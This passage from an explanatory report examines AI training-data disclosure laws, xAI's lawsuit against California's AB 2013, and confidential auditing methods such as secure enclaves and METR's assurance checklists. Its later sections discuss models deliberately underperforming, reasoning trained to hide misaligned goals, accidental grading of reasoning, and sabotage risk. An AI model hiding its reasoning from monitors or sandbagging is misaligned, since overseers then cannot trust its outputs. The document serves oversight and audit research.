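These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation, request further information to check compliance, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer to a formal request. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens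 job applicants, and did not change these documentation duties.

### Safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk and requires developers to disclose very little about training. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer that relies on data filtering as a safeguard might describe the filter in its framework, but it does not have to say what data it used.

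SB 53 could still make voluntary claims about training more believable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a developer's models or how the developer manages them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. If a company announced that it had removed every document on nerve agents from its training data, knowing that it hadn't, the state's attorney general could sue. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that was honestly mistaken about its training might well escape a penalty.

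Outsiders can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers, because coverage depends on the number of training operations, which is part of the secret recipe. If Jared Kaplan of Anthropic counted operations the way the law does, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold. In that case, California requires no report on them, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, but they won't have to disclose their training recipes.

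### Letting developers judge their own trade secrets

When these laws were still bills, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers would be able to hide almost anything. Bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois required developers to publish their safety plans but let them redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. Developers had to describe and justify each redaction as far as they could without revealing the secret. All the bills except California's also let the attorney general ask for the unredacted version, but none set out a way for the state to contest a redaction.

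A company could therefore use a weak trade secret claim to hide something embarrassing. Hattingh was more concerned about genuine trade secrets that the public needs to know. If a company invented an efficient safety test that rivals could copy from the basic idea alone, it could redact the whole description and still comply, and readers couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. Developers would also submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

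California adopted neither change. Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must still describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could ask for that text, but the developer does not have to send it to anyone in the meantime. New York's amended Act has much the same clause. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that California also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports on what developers submit.

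Anthropic's report on its grading errors leaves out some text to protect intellectual property, and readers can't tell whether that text bears on safety. If a rule like Hattingh's had covered the report, an official could have read the omitted text and pressed Anthropic to publish it if the public needed it.

### California's law on training data

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish facts about their training data. It also took effect on 1 January 2026, and it applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022, however small the company. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when it collected the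 data, whether and why it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

Developers need to post only a "high-level summary". The law does not define how detailed that summary must be and sets no penalty of its own. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the attorney general would enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, at the office's discretion.

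OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups the data into broad sources, such as public material and data from partners. It says the company began collecting data around 2018, while the company's EU form for GPT-6 Astra gives a date of about March 2013. The dates may refer to different things, but a reader of both legally required documents still can't tell how old the training data are.

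### xAI's case against the law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary of its own. In January it asked a federal court to block AB 2013 while the case continued.

In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers relied first on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. They argued that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. A trade secret has value only while its owner can keep it from others, so on this argument forced publication destroys the property. For example, they said, many developers might collect legal rulings from the courts' own websites, but some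 may use less obvious sources. A rival that learned of a better source could collect the same data.

xAI also argued that the information is useless to consumers, who care how well a model performs. This is the crash-test objection again, and it fails here too for claims about what a developer did.

On some topics, such as whether a developer cleaned its data, the lawyers objected only if the law required more than a "yes" or "no". They came close to conceding that short factual answers reveal no secret, which supports the case for asking developers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about safety.

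The company's second claim was that AB 2013 violates its right to free speech by dictating what developers must say. The First Amendment generally protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and US courts extend this protection to companies. xAI argued that the court should therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is closely tailored to that reason. The company also called the law too vague, since a developer can't know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

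### The pesticide precedent

The property claim depends heavily on Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co., a 1984 US Supreme Court case. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on their health and environmental effects. Monsanto said this data had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the agency release much of this kind of data to the public, and Monsanto argued that this amounted to taking its property.

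The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep data confidential if the company marked them as trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in that period could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might publish its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so publishing those data would not be a taking. Monsanto also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law promised nothing.

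The Court left the law in place, although Hattingh writes that it struck down part of it. The Court held that Monsanto could sue the government for payment, so the lower court should not have blocked the disclosure. This makes the precedent less helpful to xAI, which wants a court to stop enforcement. xAI responds that AB 2013 gives it no way to get compensation.

If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, xAI's claim is much stronger for Grok-1 than for Grok-4. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, so it had no reason to expect that it would have to describe that model's data. It released Grok-4 in July 2025, ten months after the governor signed the law, and the claim should be weaker still for models that xAI starts training now. But courts might not apply the same reasoning, because Monsanto got a pesticide registration in return for its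 data, and nobody needs a licence to release a chatbot. Hattingh thinks it only arguable that market access counts as a benefit a state can offer in exchange for disclosure.

Some judges have also found that companies could expect secrecy even though nobody had promised it. In 2002 a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients when doing so could reduce health risks. The court relied on a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that generous redaction rules could create the same expectation among AI developers. If a state lets developers withhold trade secrets now, they may later argue that they relied on that rule when they invested.

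### Why the court refused to block AB 2013

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. xAI had acknowledged that many AI developers use overlapping datasets. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way.

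A company in this position has to describe a secret well enough to prove that it exists, without making it public. Courts can accept confidential evidence under seal, which makes this easier.

On free speech, Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives customers information that helps them choose between products. The state therefore had to pass an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, by showing that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary. PPC Land reports that Bernal thought it "strained credulity" to say that no consumer could use the information. The evidence did not yet show whether the law demands more than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but xAI needed to show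 that it was likely to win.

Before the ruling, Sokhansanj had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries under AB 2013, which was a practical problem for xAI. If California accepts summaries as general as theirs, developers can obey the law without revealing trade secrets. AB 2013 requires very little disclosure, which is the state's best defence of it but also means that it does little for safety assurance.

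### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its answer of July 2026, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state argued that developers need to give only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

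Supporters of the law also sent briefs to the court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels on food. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about products, which would help California.

The comparison with food labels works for broad data sources, but a label lists ingredients, not cooking instructions. xAI worries that the state could demand the instructions next. In a March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has no limiting principle. Judge Danielle Forrest raised a similar point at the hearing on 18 November 2026, asking California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If a state can demand a list of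 data sources because consumers might want it, it could use the same argument to demand a reward function.

Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily, so the decision may not settle whether it is constitutional. The judges could also temporarily block only part of the law, as the same court did in November with California's climate disclosure rules. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

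### Telling the public and telling a regulator

Most of these legal disputes depend on who receives the information. A data mixture stops being a trade secret if the developer publishes it, but not if the developer gives it to an official who must keep it confidential.

The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in the Monsanto case. It said that an owner loses the property right by disclosing the information to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. xAI's lawyers quoted the part about losing the right but left out the condition. They also cited a court order protecting training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that such data are trade secrets. Such orders let opposing lawyers use confidential material but forbid them to spread it, so the example also shows that a developer can be made to reveal its data to someone without losing trade secret protection.

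Telling a regulator in confidence also avoids much of the free speech problem. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, which courts normally examine more strictly than a duty to report to the government. But courts can still apply strict scrutiny to reporting duties, as the Ninth Circuit did in 2024 with a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content to the state, which would then publish the reports.

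Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches. Oregon requires drug companies to report to the state on their prices, and the state may publish a trade secret from those reports only if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit upheld that law in 2025. xAI argued that AB 2013 is worse than Oregon's law because nobody weighs the public interest case by case and developers can't mark anything as confidential. Under an AI law modeled on Oregon's, developers would send officials the full facts, and officials would decide which ones the public needs. Such a law would address both of xAI's complaints and closely resemble Hattingh's proposal.

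The drawback of confidential reporting is that the public learns only what the regulator chooses to say. A law can give the AI Office excellent evidence about a filter and still leave customers as uncertain as before.

### Which facts about training the laws bring out

The table compares three sets of disclosure duties. It leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't specifically require developers to disclose any of the facts in the table.

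| Fact about training | EU documentation, for regulators on request | EU summary, for the public | AB 2013, for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer filtered the data | Methods | Measures against illegal content | Whether and why it cleaned the data |
| Synthetic data | Where the data came from | Which general-purpose models wrote them | Whether the developer used any |
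| Amount of computation | Yes | No | No |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Whether any reward function received the written reasoning | Only if regulators ask | No | No |

The law mostly does not require developers to tell the public the facts behind their safety claims. A developer that filtered out documents on nerve agents could satisfy AB 2013 by writing that it had cleaned its data to remove harmful content. Readers would learn that a filter existed, but not what it removed or how much it missed. Developers do not have to tell the public anything about rewards or the order of the training stages.

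Trade secrecy largely doesn't keep training recipes from European regulators. The AI Office can ask how a filter worked, and it can probably ask whether any reward function received the model's written reasoning. The threat of a fine gives developers more reason to check their answers than they have when making a voluntary statement in a system card. But regulators still receive the developer's own account. If asked before it ran its detection system, OpenAI would probably have said in good faith that its policy forbade grading the reasoning. To find any grading that happened despite the policy, officials would have to ask for the reward inputs themselves, or at least for the results of a proper search.

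The Office could also ask how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a figure the company withheld from the public. With that figure, officials could judge better than Redwood Research did whether the accidental grading mattered, but Article 78 would stop them from passing it on.

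## Ways to show an auditor the recipe without publishing it

The argument's fourth premise is that telling an auditor in confidence does not give everyone else good reason to believe the developer. Whether that is right depends partly on how much the auditor sees. A developer that expects a leak will show very little, and even an honest auditor can't vouch for a filter they weren't allowed to examine. Lawyers, bank inspectors and drug regulators have long had ways to review confidential material, and AI companies have begun to try some of them.

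### Contracts, locked rooms and company laptops

The simplest arrangement is a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which the auditor promises not to pass on what it learns. The contract lets the developer sue after a leak but cannot prevent one. By then, rivals may already have the information, and the developer would have to prove where they got it.

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by making auditors read the material on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in patent lawsuits. Reviewers read the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and take no copies away, and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room at the bank and read-only access to its systems. An AI developer could also lend auditors its own laptops, record which files they open,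 and have lawyers check the auditors' notes before the notes leave the building.

These precautions protect large files better than short facts, because an auditor could not memorise a file of demonstrations but could easily remember a data mixture. Auditors on site may also learn things nobody meant to show them, by overhearing a conversation or talking to staff who are less guarded in person.

Charnock and colleagues still think on-site access can be safer than remote access, which often exposes login credentials over the internet. They also suggest a cooling-off period before an auditor may join one of the developer's competitors. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, auditors could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. This is a good answer to a company that calls audits too dangerous, because the company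 already accepts a larger risk than a few auditors using borrowed laptops would pose. Its researchers work with the recipe every day and can resign whenever they like.

### Clean teams and divided secrets

Companies planning a merger have a similar problem. They need to compare prices and customers before the deal closes, but if it falls through they will still be competitors. They often give the sensitive files to a clean team, a small group that takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. The team might report that the merger would save $40 million a year without revealing what either company pays its suppliers.

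Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors borrow this method. Two or three people could read the reward functions and the training code, and the rest of the audit firm would see only their conclusions. Fewer people could then leak the recipe, but their colleagues would have little chance of catching their mistakes.

A developer can also split the recipe among several auditors so that none of them could rebuild the whole. One might examine the data filter, another the rewards and a third the final fine-tuning. However, the auditors can miss problems that lie outside their assigned parts. Suppose the first auditor confirms that the developer removed documents on nerve agents from the pretraining data. If the developer put similar documents back during mid-training, and no auditor was assigned that stage, every report could be accurate and the model would still have learned the material.

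A lead auditor could make sure no training stage goes unchecked by keeping a complete list of the stages and the name of the person checking each one. The list reveals the order of the stages but none of the data, settings or rewards, so the developer would disclose fairly little.

### Querying data without seeing it

In a query system, the auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the secret data, and the auditor receives only the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes an early use of this method outside language models. In 2023, researchers studied data on which videos the French platform Dailymotion had shown its users, without seeing the data themselves. They used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

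OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how OpenMined and EleutherAI, a research group, later tried the method on training data. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, made up of a private dataset from the UK AI Security Institute and parts of two existing collections. The outside evaluator wanted to know whether the documents contained information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

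The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI could read the program and ask for changes before running it. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and sent back only a summary.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
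|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search used keywords, and OpenMined says searching by meaning could do better. Even a weak search can disprove a developer's claim to have removed everything. If a filter had missed five documents and the search had an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the search would find at least one about 99% of the time, because the chance of missing all five is 0.4 to the power of five, or about 0.01.

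The chances are not really independent, though, because many of the documents that the search missed were of the same kind, about products and laboratory supplies. A developer's keyword filter might well miss such documents too, in which case the auditor's search would find nothing and appear to confirm that the filter had worked.

The evaluator could calculate these percentages only because the relevant documents were already known, which won't be true of a real company's data. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before running it remotely. An auditor could also ask the developer to add some known documents to a copy of the data and see how many the search finds.

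Answers to an auditor's questions can leak secrets. Someone who asks how many documents are in a dataset, and then how many didn't come from a particular website, can subtract to find how many did. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that used some common defences. The system answered only questions about totals, averages and similar statistics, added random noise to each result, and hid any result below five.

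Those rules protect individual people, but they suit training recipes badly. The noise in that pilot would typically change a simple count by about one, which is negligible in a data mixture of trillions of tokens. An auditor could therefore learn precisely what share of the data is web text, which the developer wants to keep secret. But if a filter had missed three documents on nerve agents, the rule about small results would hide that from the auditor. For training data, it would make more sense to allow a limited number of yes-or-no questions and have the developer review each one.

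Letting the developer review the auditor's question creates a different problem, because the developer then knows what the auditor is looking for. OpenMined also says it still needs a way to assure evaluators that a query ran as specified and on the promised data. Without that assurance, a dishonest developer could run the query on a cleaner copy of the data.

### Keeping the auditor's questions secret too

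OpenMined has tested a way for a developer and an auditor to keep their secrets from each other. It uses secure enclaves, protected parts of chips that run code the chips' owners can't read or alter. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

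Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide. The team also warned that in larger systems, the timing of messages between chips might reveal information. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a procedure, but neither used it to protect a real secret.

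In 2026, Google let AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's proprietary models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used unpublished prompts about dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

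But some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's own services also signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would therefore have to trust the company about both the uninspected code and the accuracy of the report.

Both trials tested models, not training data. In principle, the same set-up could let an auditor search a developer's secret dataset without revealing the search, so the developer wouldn't know which documents to remove beforehand. Limiting the answer to yes or no would protect the developer from a search that copies the data into its answer.

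### Four levels of assurance

These arrangements determine how safely a developer can show its recipe, but not how much of it an auditor needs to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The table shows what they say about training. Proof of training, which appears at the third level, is evidence that a model came from the stated training process.

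| Level | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | The company's statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Available in January 2026 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Samples of training logs, parts of the data, records of computer use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud |
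| 3: high | The training data, detailed logs, proof of training | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware supplies |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records and checks of the hardware, including taking some apart | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

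OpenAI's accidental grading of written reasoning shows how much the level can matter. At level 1, an auditor would have seen only the company's policy. At level 2, checking 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the problem. At level 3, the auditor could have searched all the logs. Level 4 would also protect against doctored logs, though nobody has accused OpenAI of doctoring its logs.

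Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, a thousand times the cost of a $5 million annual audit. Timing is a greater concern, because the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026, and both levels depend on technology that was not yet ready.

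### What auditors have seen so far

In March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, but the pilots most relevant to training recipes began at OpenAI in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

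Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions was whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI promised them selected versions of models saved during training, relevant training data and records of how it had intervened in the training.

Transluce agreed to a shorter, six-week pilot starting in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff would work on devices supplied by OpenAI and could read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI had to approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce said this was not the "employee-level" access that outsiders had hoped for.

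These pilots roughly correspond to level 2 for training information, and they came several months later than Brundage and colleagues had estimated. But an audit at that level relies on the samples representing the rest, and the auditor has little reason to assume they do if the developer chooses them. This soon became a dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

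If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to say something useful about that part, but not much about OpenAI's training in general. Strong security doesn't help with this, because it protects the documents the developer provides but doesn't show whether the developer has left most of them out.

Demand for audits is growing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Illinois has also passed SB 315, which requires large developers to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year.

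### How drug companies keep a recipe from their own customers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-established procedure for reviewing a manufacturing secret on behalf of people who never see it. Many drug companies buy a pill's active ingredient from another manufacturer. When the buyer seeks approval to sell the pill, the FDA wants to know how the ingredient was made, but the supplier doesn't want to reveal its method to a customer who might copy it or tell a competitor.

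The supplier can put the details in a drug master file and send it directly to the FDA. The file might describe each chemical reaction, the solvents, the likely impurities and the tests for them. The FDA ordinarily doesn't review the file at this point, and it never approves a file separately from an application. The supplier then writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when reviewing a particular customer's application, and the customer includes a copy of the letter in that application.

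FDA reviewers read the file to decide whether the ingredient is suitable for that pill. If they find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that the file has deficiencies. The FDA can also inspect the factory, so it doesn't rely entirely on the file. If the FDA approves the pill, patients and pharmacists learn that the manufacturing method was acceptable without learning what it was. One file can support applications from many customers.

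Federal rules also require a supplier that wants to change the information in its file to tell the FDA. The supplier must notify every customer authorised to rely on the file before making the change, so that customers can update their own applications.

An AI developer could use the same system when a hospital wants to build a medical assistant on the developer's model. The developer would send the recipe to a regulator or auditor, and the hospital would supply a letter of authorisation instead. The reviewer could then tell the hospital whether the developer's claims about patient records in the training data were correct. The review would also have a clear purpose, which is to judge the recipe for one use, not to certify the model as safe in general.

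A regulator can have access to the method and still miss a hazard. In 2011 the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making valsartan, a blood pressure drug. The process produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Regulators and manufacturers had not expected NDMA to form, so they had not been testing for it. The discovery came after a customer's test detected an unknown substance and the customer complained in June 2018, according to the FDA's warning letter to the company that year.

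An auditor reading a training recipe could miss a danger in the same way. Before researchers discovered subliminal learning in 2025, an auditor would have had no particular reason to worry about a dataset of number sequences written by another model. Access to the recipe therefore doesn't replace tests of the finished product, which exposed the problem in the valsartan case.

### Where the comparison breaks down

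AI developers change their recipes constantly, whereas a drug company may make an ingredient the same way for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to lapse when something important changes, but admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as important.

This objection is strongest for audits of a company's current practices, and for models that the company keeps updating. It is much weaker for a particular set of released weights, whose training is over. If an auditor confirms that no reward function received the written reasoning during that training, the finding still holds after the company starts work on its next model. Customers would only need to know that they are still using the version the auditor examined.

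FDA reviewers also have detailed standards to apply. After the valsartan recalls, the agency set an acceptable daily intake for NDMA of 96 billionths of a gram. An AI auditor has no equivalent limit for how many documents on nerve agents a filter may miss. Anthropic chose its own target of keeping accidental exposure of reasoning below 0.1% of episodes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so good standards may take a while.

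Auditors can still check many factual claims without such standards. For example, they can establish whether any exposure occurred without knowing how much is dangerous. But they need standards to conclude that a filter was good enough or that the training was safe, and these are the conclusions customers care about most.

Using the same auditors for competing companies is harder. FDA reviewers also read the secrets of rival manufacturers, but they are public employees who face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, and they don't depend on those manufacturers for their next contract. AI companies have a much smaller pool of private experts. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have the necessary mix of skills and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers.

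An auditor could leak a secret by accident. After seeing one company solve a difficult training problem, an auditor might ask a rival whether it has considered a certain kind of data, and the question alone could help the rival. Using a separate team for each client would help, but it would require more auditors, who are already scarce. A public body such as the EU's AI Office could avoid some of these conflicts, and the AI Office already has a legal duty to protect what it reads.

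The FDA's greatest advantage may be its power to withhold approval. If a supplier won't answer the reviewers' questions, the FDA doesn't approve the customer's pill, and the supplier loses the sale. OpenAI, however, can refuse Transluce's request for another file and still release its next model.

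## How far the public can rely on an auditor bound to secrecy

An auditor who reads a secret training recipe can usually publish only conclusions about it. Other people have good reason to believe those conclusions if the auditor knows enough to ask the right questions, sees enough evidence to answer them, has nothing to gain from a favourable answer, is free to publish an unfavourable one, and checks the developer's claims instead of taking them on trust. A serious failure on one condition can make the conclusions unreliable even if the others are met. For example, an auditor who had access to every file but no permission to criticise would publish the same report whether the company was careful or careless.

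AI companies accept in principle that they should share some information with outsiders in confidence. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They agreed to share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. This leaves open what those actors may tell the public.

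The best available test of the five conditions is the record of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it publishes the terms of that work even when they are unflattering.

### Statements that METR took on trust

In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, measuring its abilities and having an AI system read its reasoning for signs that it was doing badly on purpose. Finding no such signs is reassuring only if training had not taught the model to keep them out of its reasoning, and test results alone cannot show whether it had. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the monitoring results were not misleading.

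Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that METR had removed some material from the GPT-5 report, including details of the checklist and its exact wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but exact wording matters in claims about training. "We did not penalise the model for revealing bad intentions" sounds much like "No grader saw the model's reasoning", but a company whose graders read the reasoning by accident might believe the first claim when the second is false.

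Two months later METR published a similar checklist, which it had sent to Anthropic while reviewing the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists ten assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. One is that there is no known reason for the written reasoning to look misleadingly readable or innocent. Under it, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

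- the model had learned its reasoning from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on outcomes, and nobody had altered the text
- the company had not directly trained the reasoning to be readable or to win human approval
- the model had received no direct penalty for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour
- the reasoning had not proved less readable or less faithful than that of other language models

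These questions are much better than a general question about company policy. For example, if a developer had fine-tuned its model on demonstrations selected for their reasoning, as Anthropic did, it would have trouble confirming that the model's reasoning came only from pretraining and outcome rewards. METR is clearly competent to ask about training.

METR has had much less opportunity to check the answers. In November 2025 it published a summary of OpenAI's answers about a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and had assumed they were true. It had little time to do more, since it sent the checklist on 5 November, received the most important answers on 10 November, and gave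 OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

The summary contains eight such statements, apart from some confidential information about METR's forecast. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were right would be about 66% (0.95^8). This is only a rough guide, because one bad process inside a company could make several statements wrong together, and a wrong statement would not necessarily overturn METR's conclusion. Still, honest mistakes are a real risk, since OpenAI later found accidental grading in several released models.

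### What METR learned by asking again

An auditor who sees no training files can still get a false answer corrected by asking follow-up questions, as METR did for Opus 4. Anthropic had said in its checklist answers that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR's questions, Anthropic looked further and revised parts of its report. METR then argued that such pressure made it easier for the model to hide misaligned goals, but still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

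METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it finished the review. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the answers. If one in ten relevant employees had known of a mistake, interviewing one at random would have had a 10% chance of finding it, and interviewing ten would have had a 65% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, and someone who knows of a mistake may be more or less willing than others to come forward.

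An easier check might involve more people. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew they were wrong could object. This only works if employees feel safe objecting. Anthropic said its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of relevant violations.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and this time it used secret facts about training to challenge a public claim. Anthropic had argued that the model was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and abilities, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After METR learned privately what had changed, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Readers learned that the changes weakened Anthropic's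 argument, but not what they were.

Anthropic told METR that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic then did a basic human review, which suggested that the unscanned tasks were no more worrying than the rest. METR reduced the severity of its objection but still told readers about the gap.

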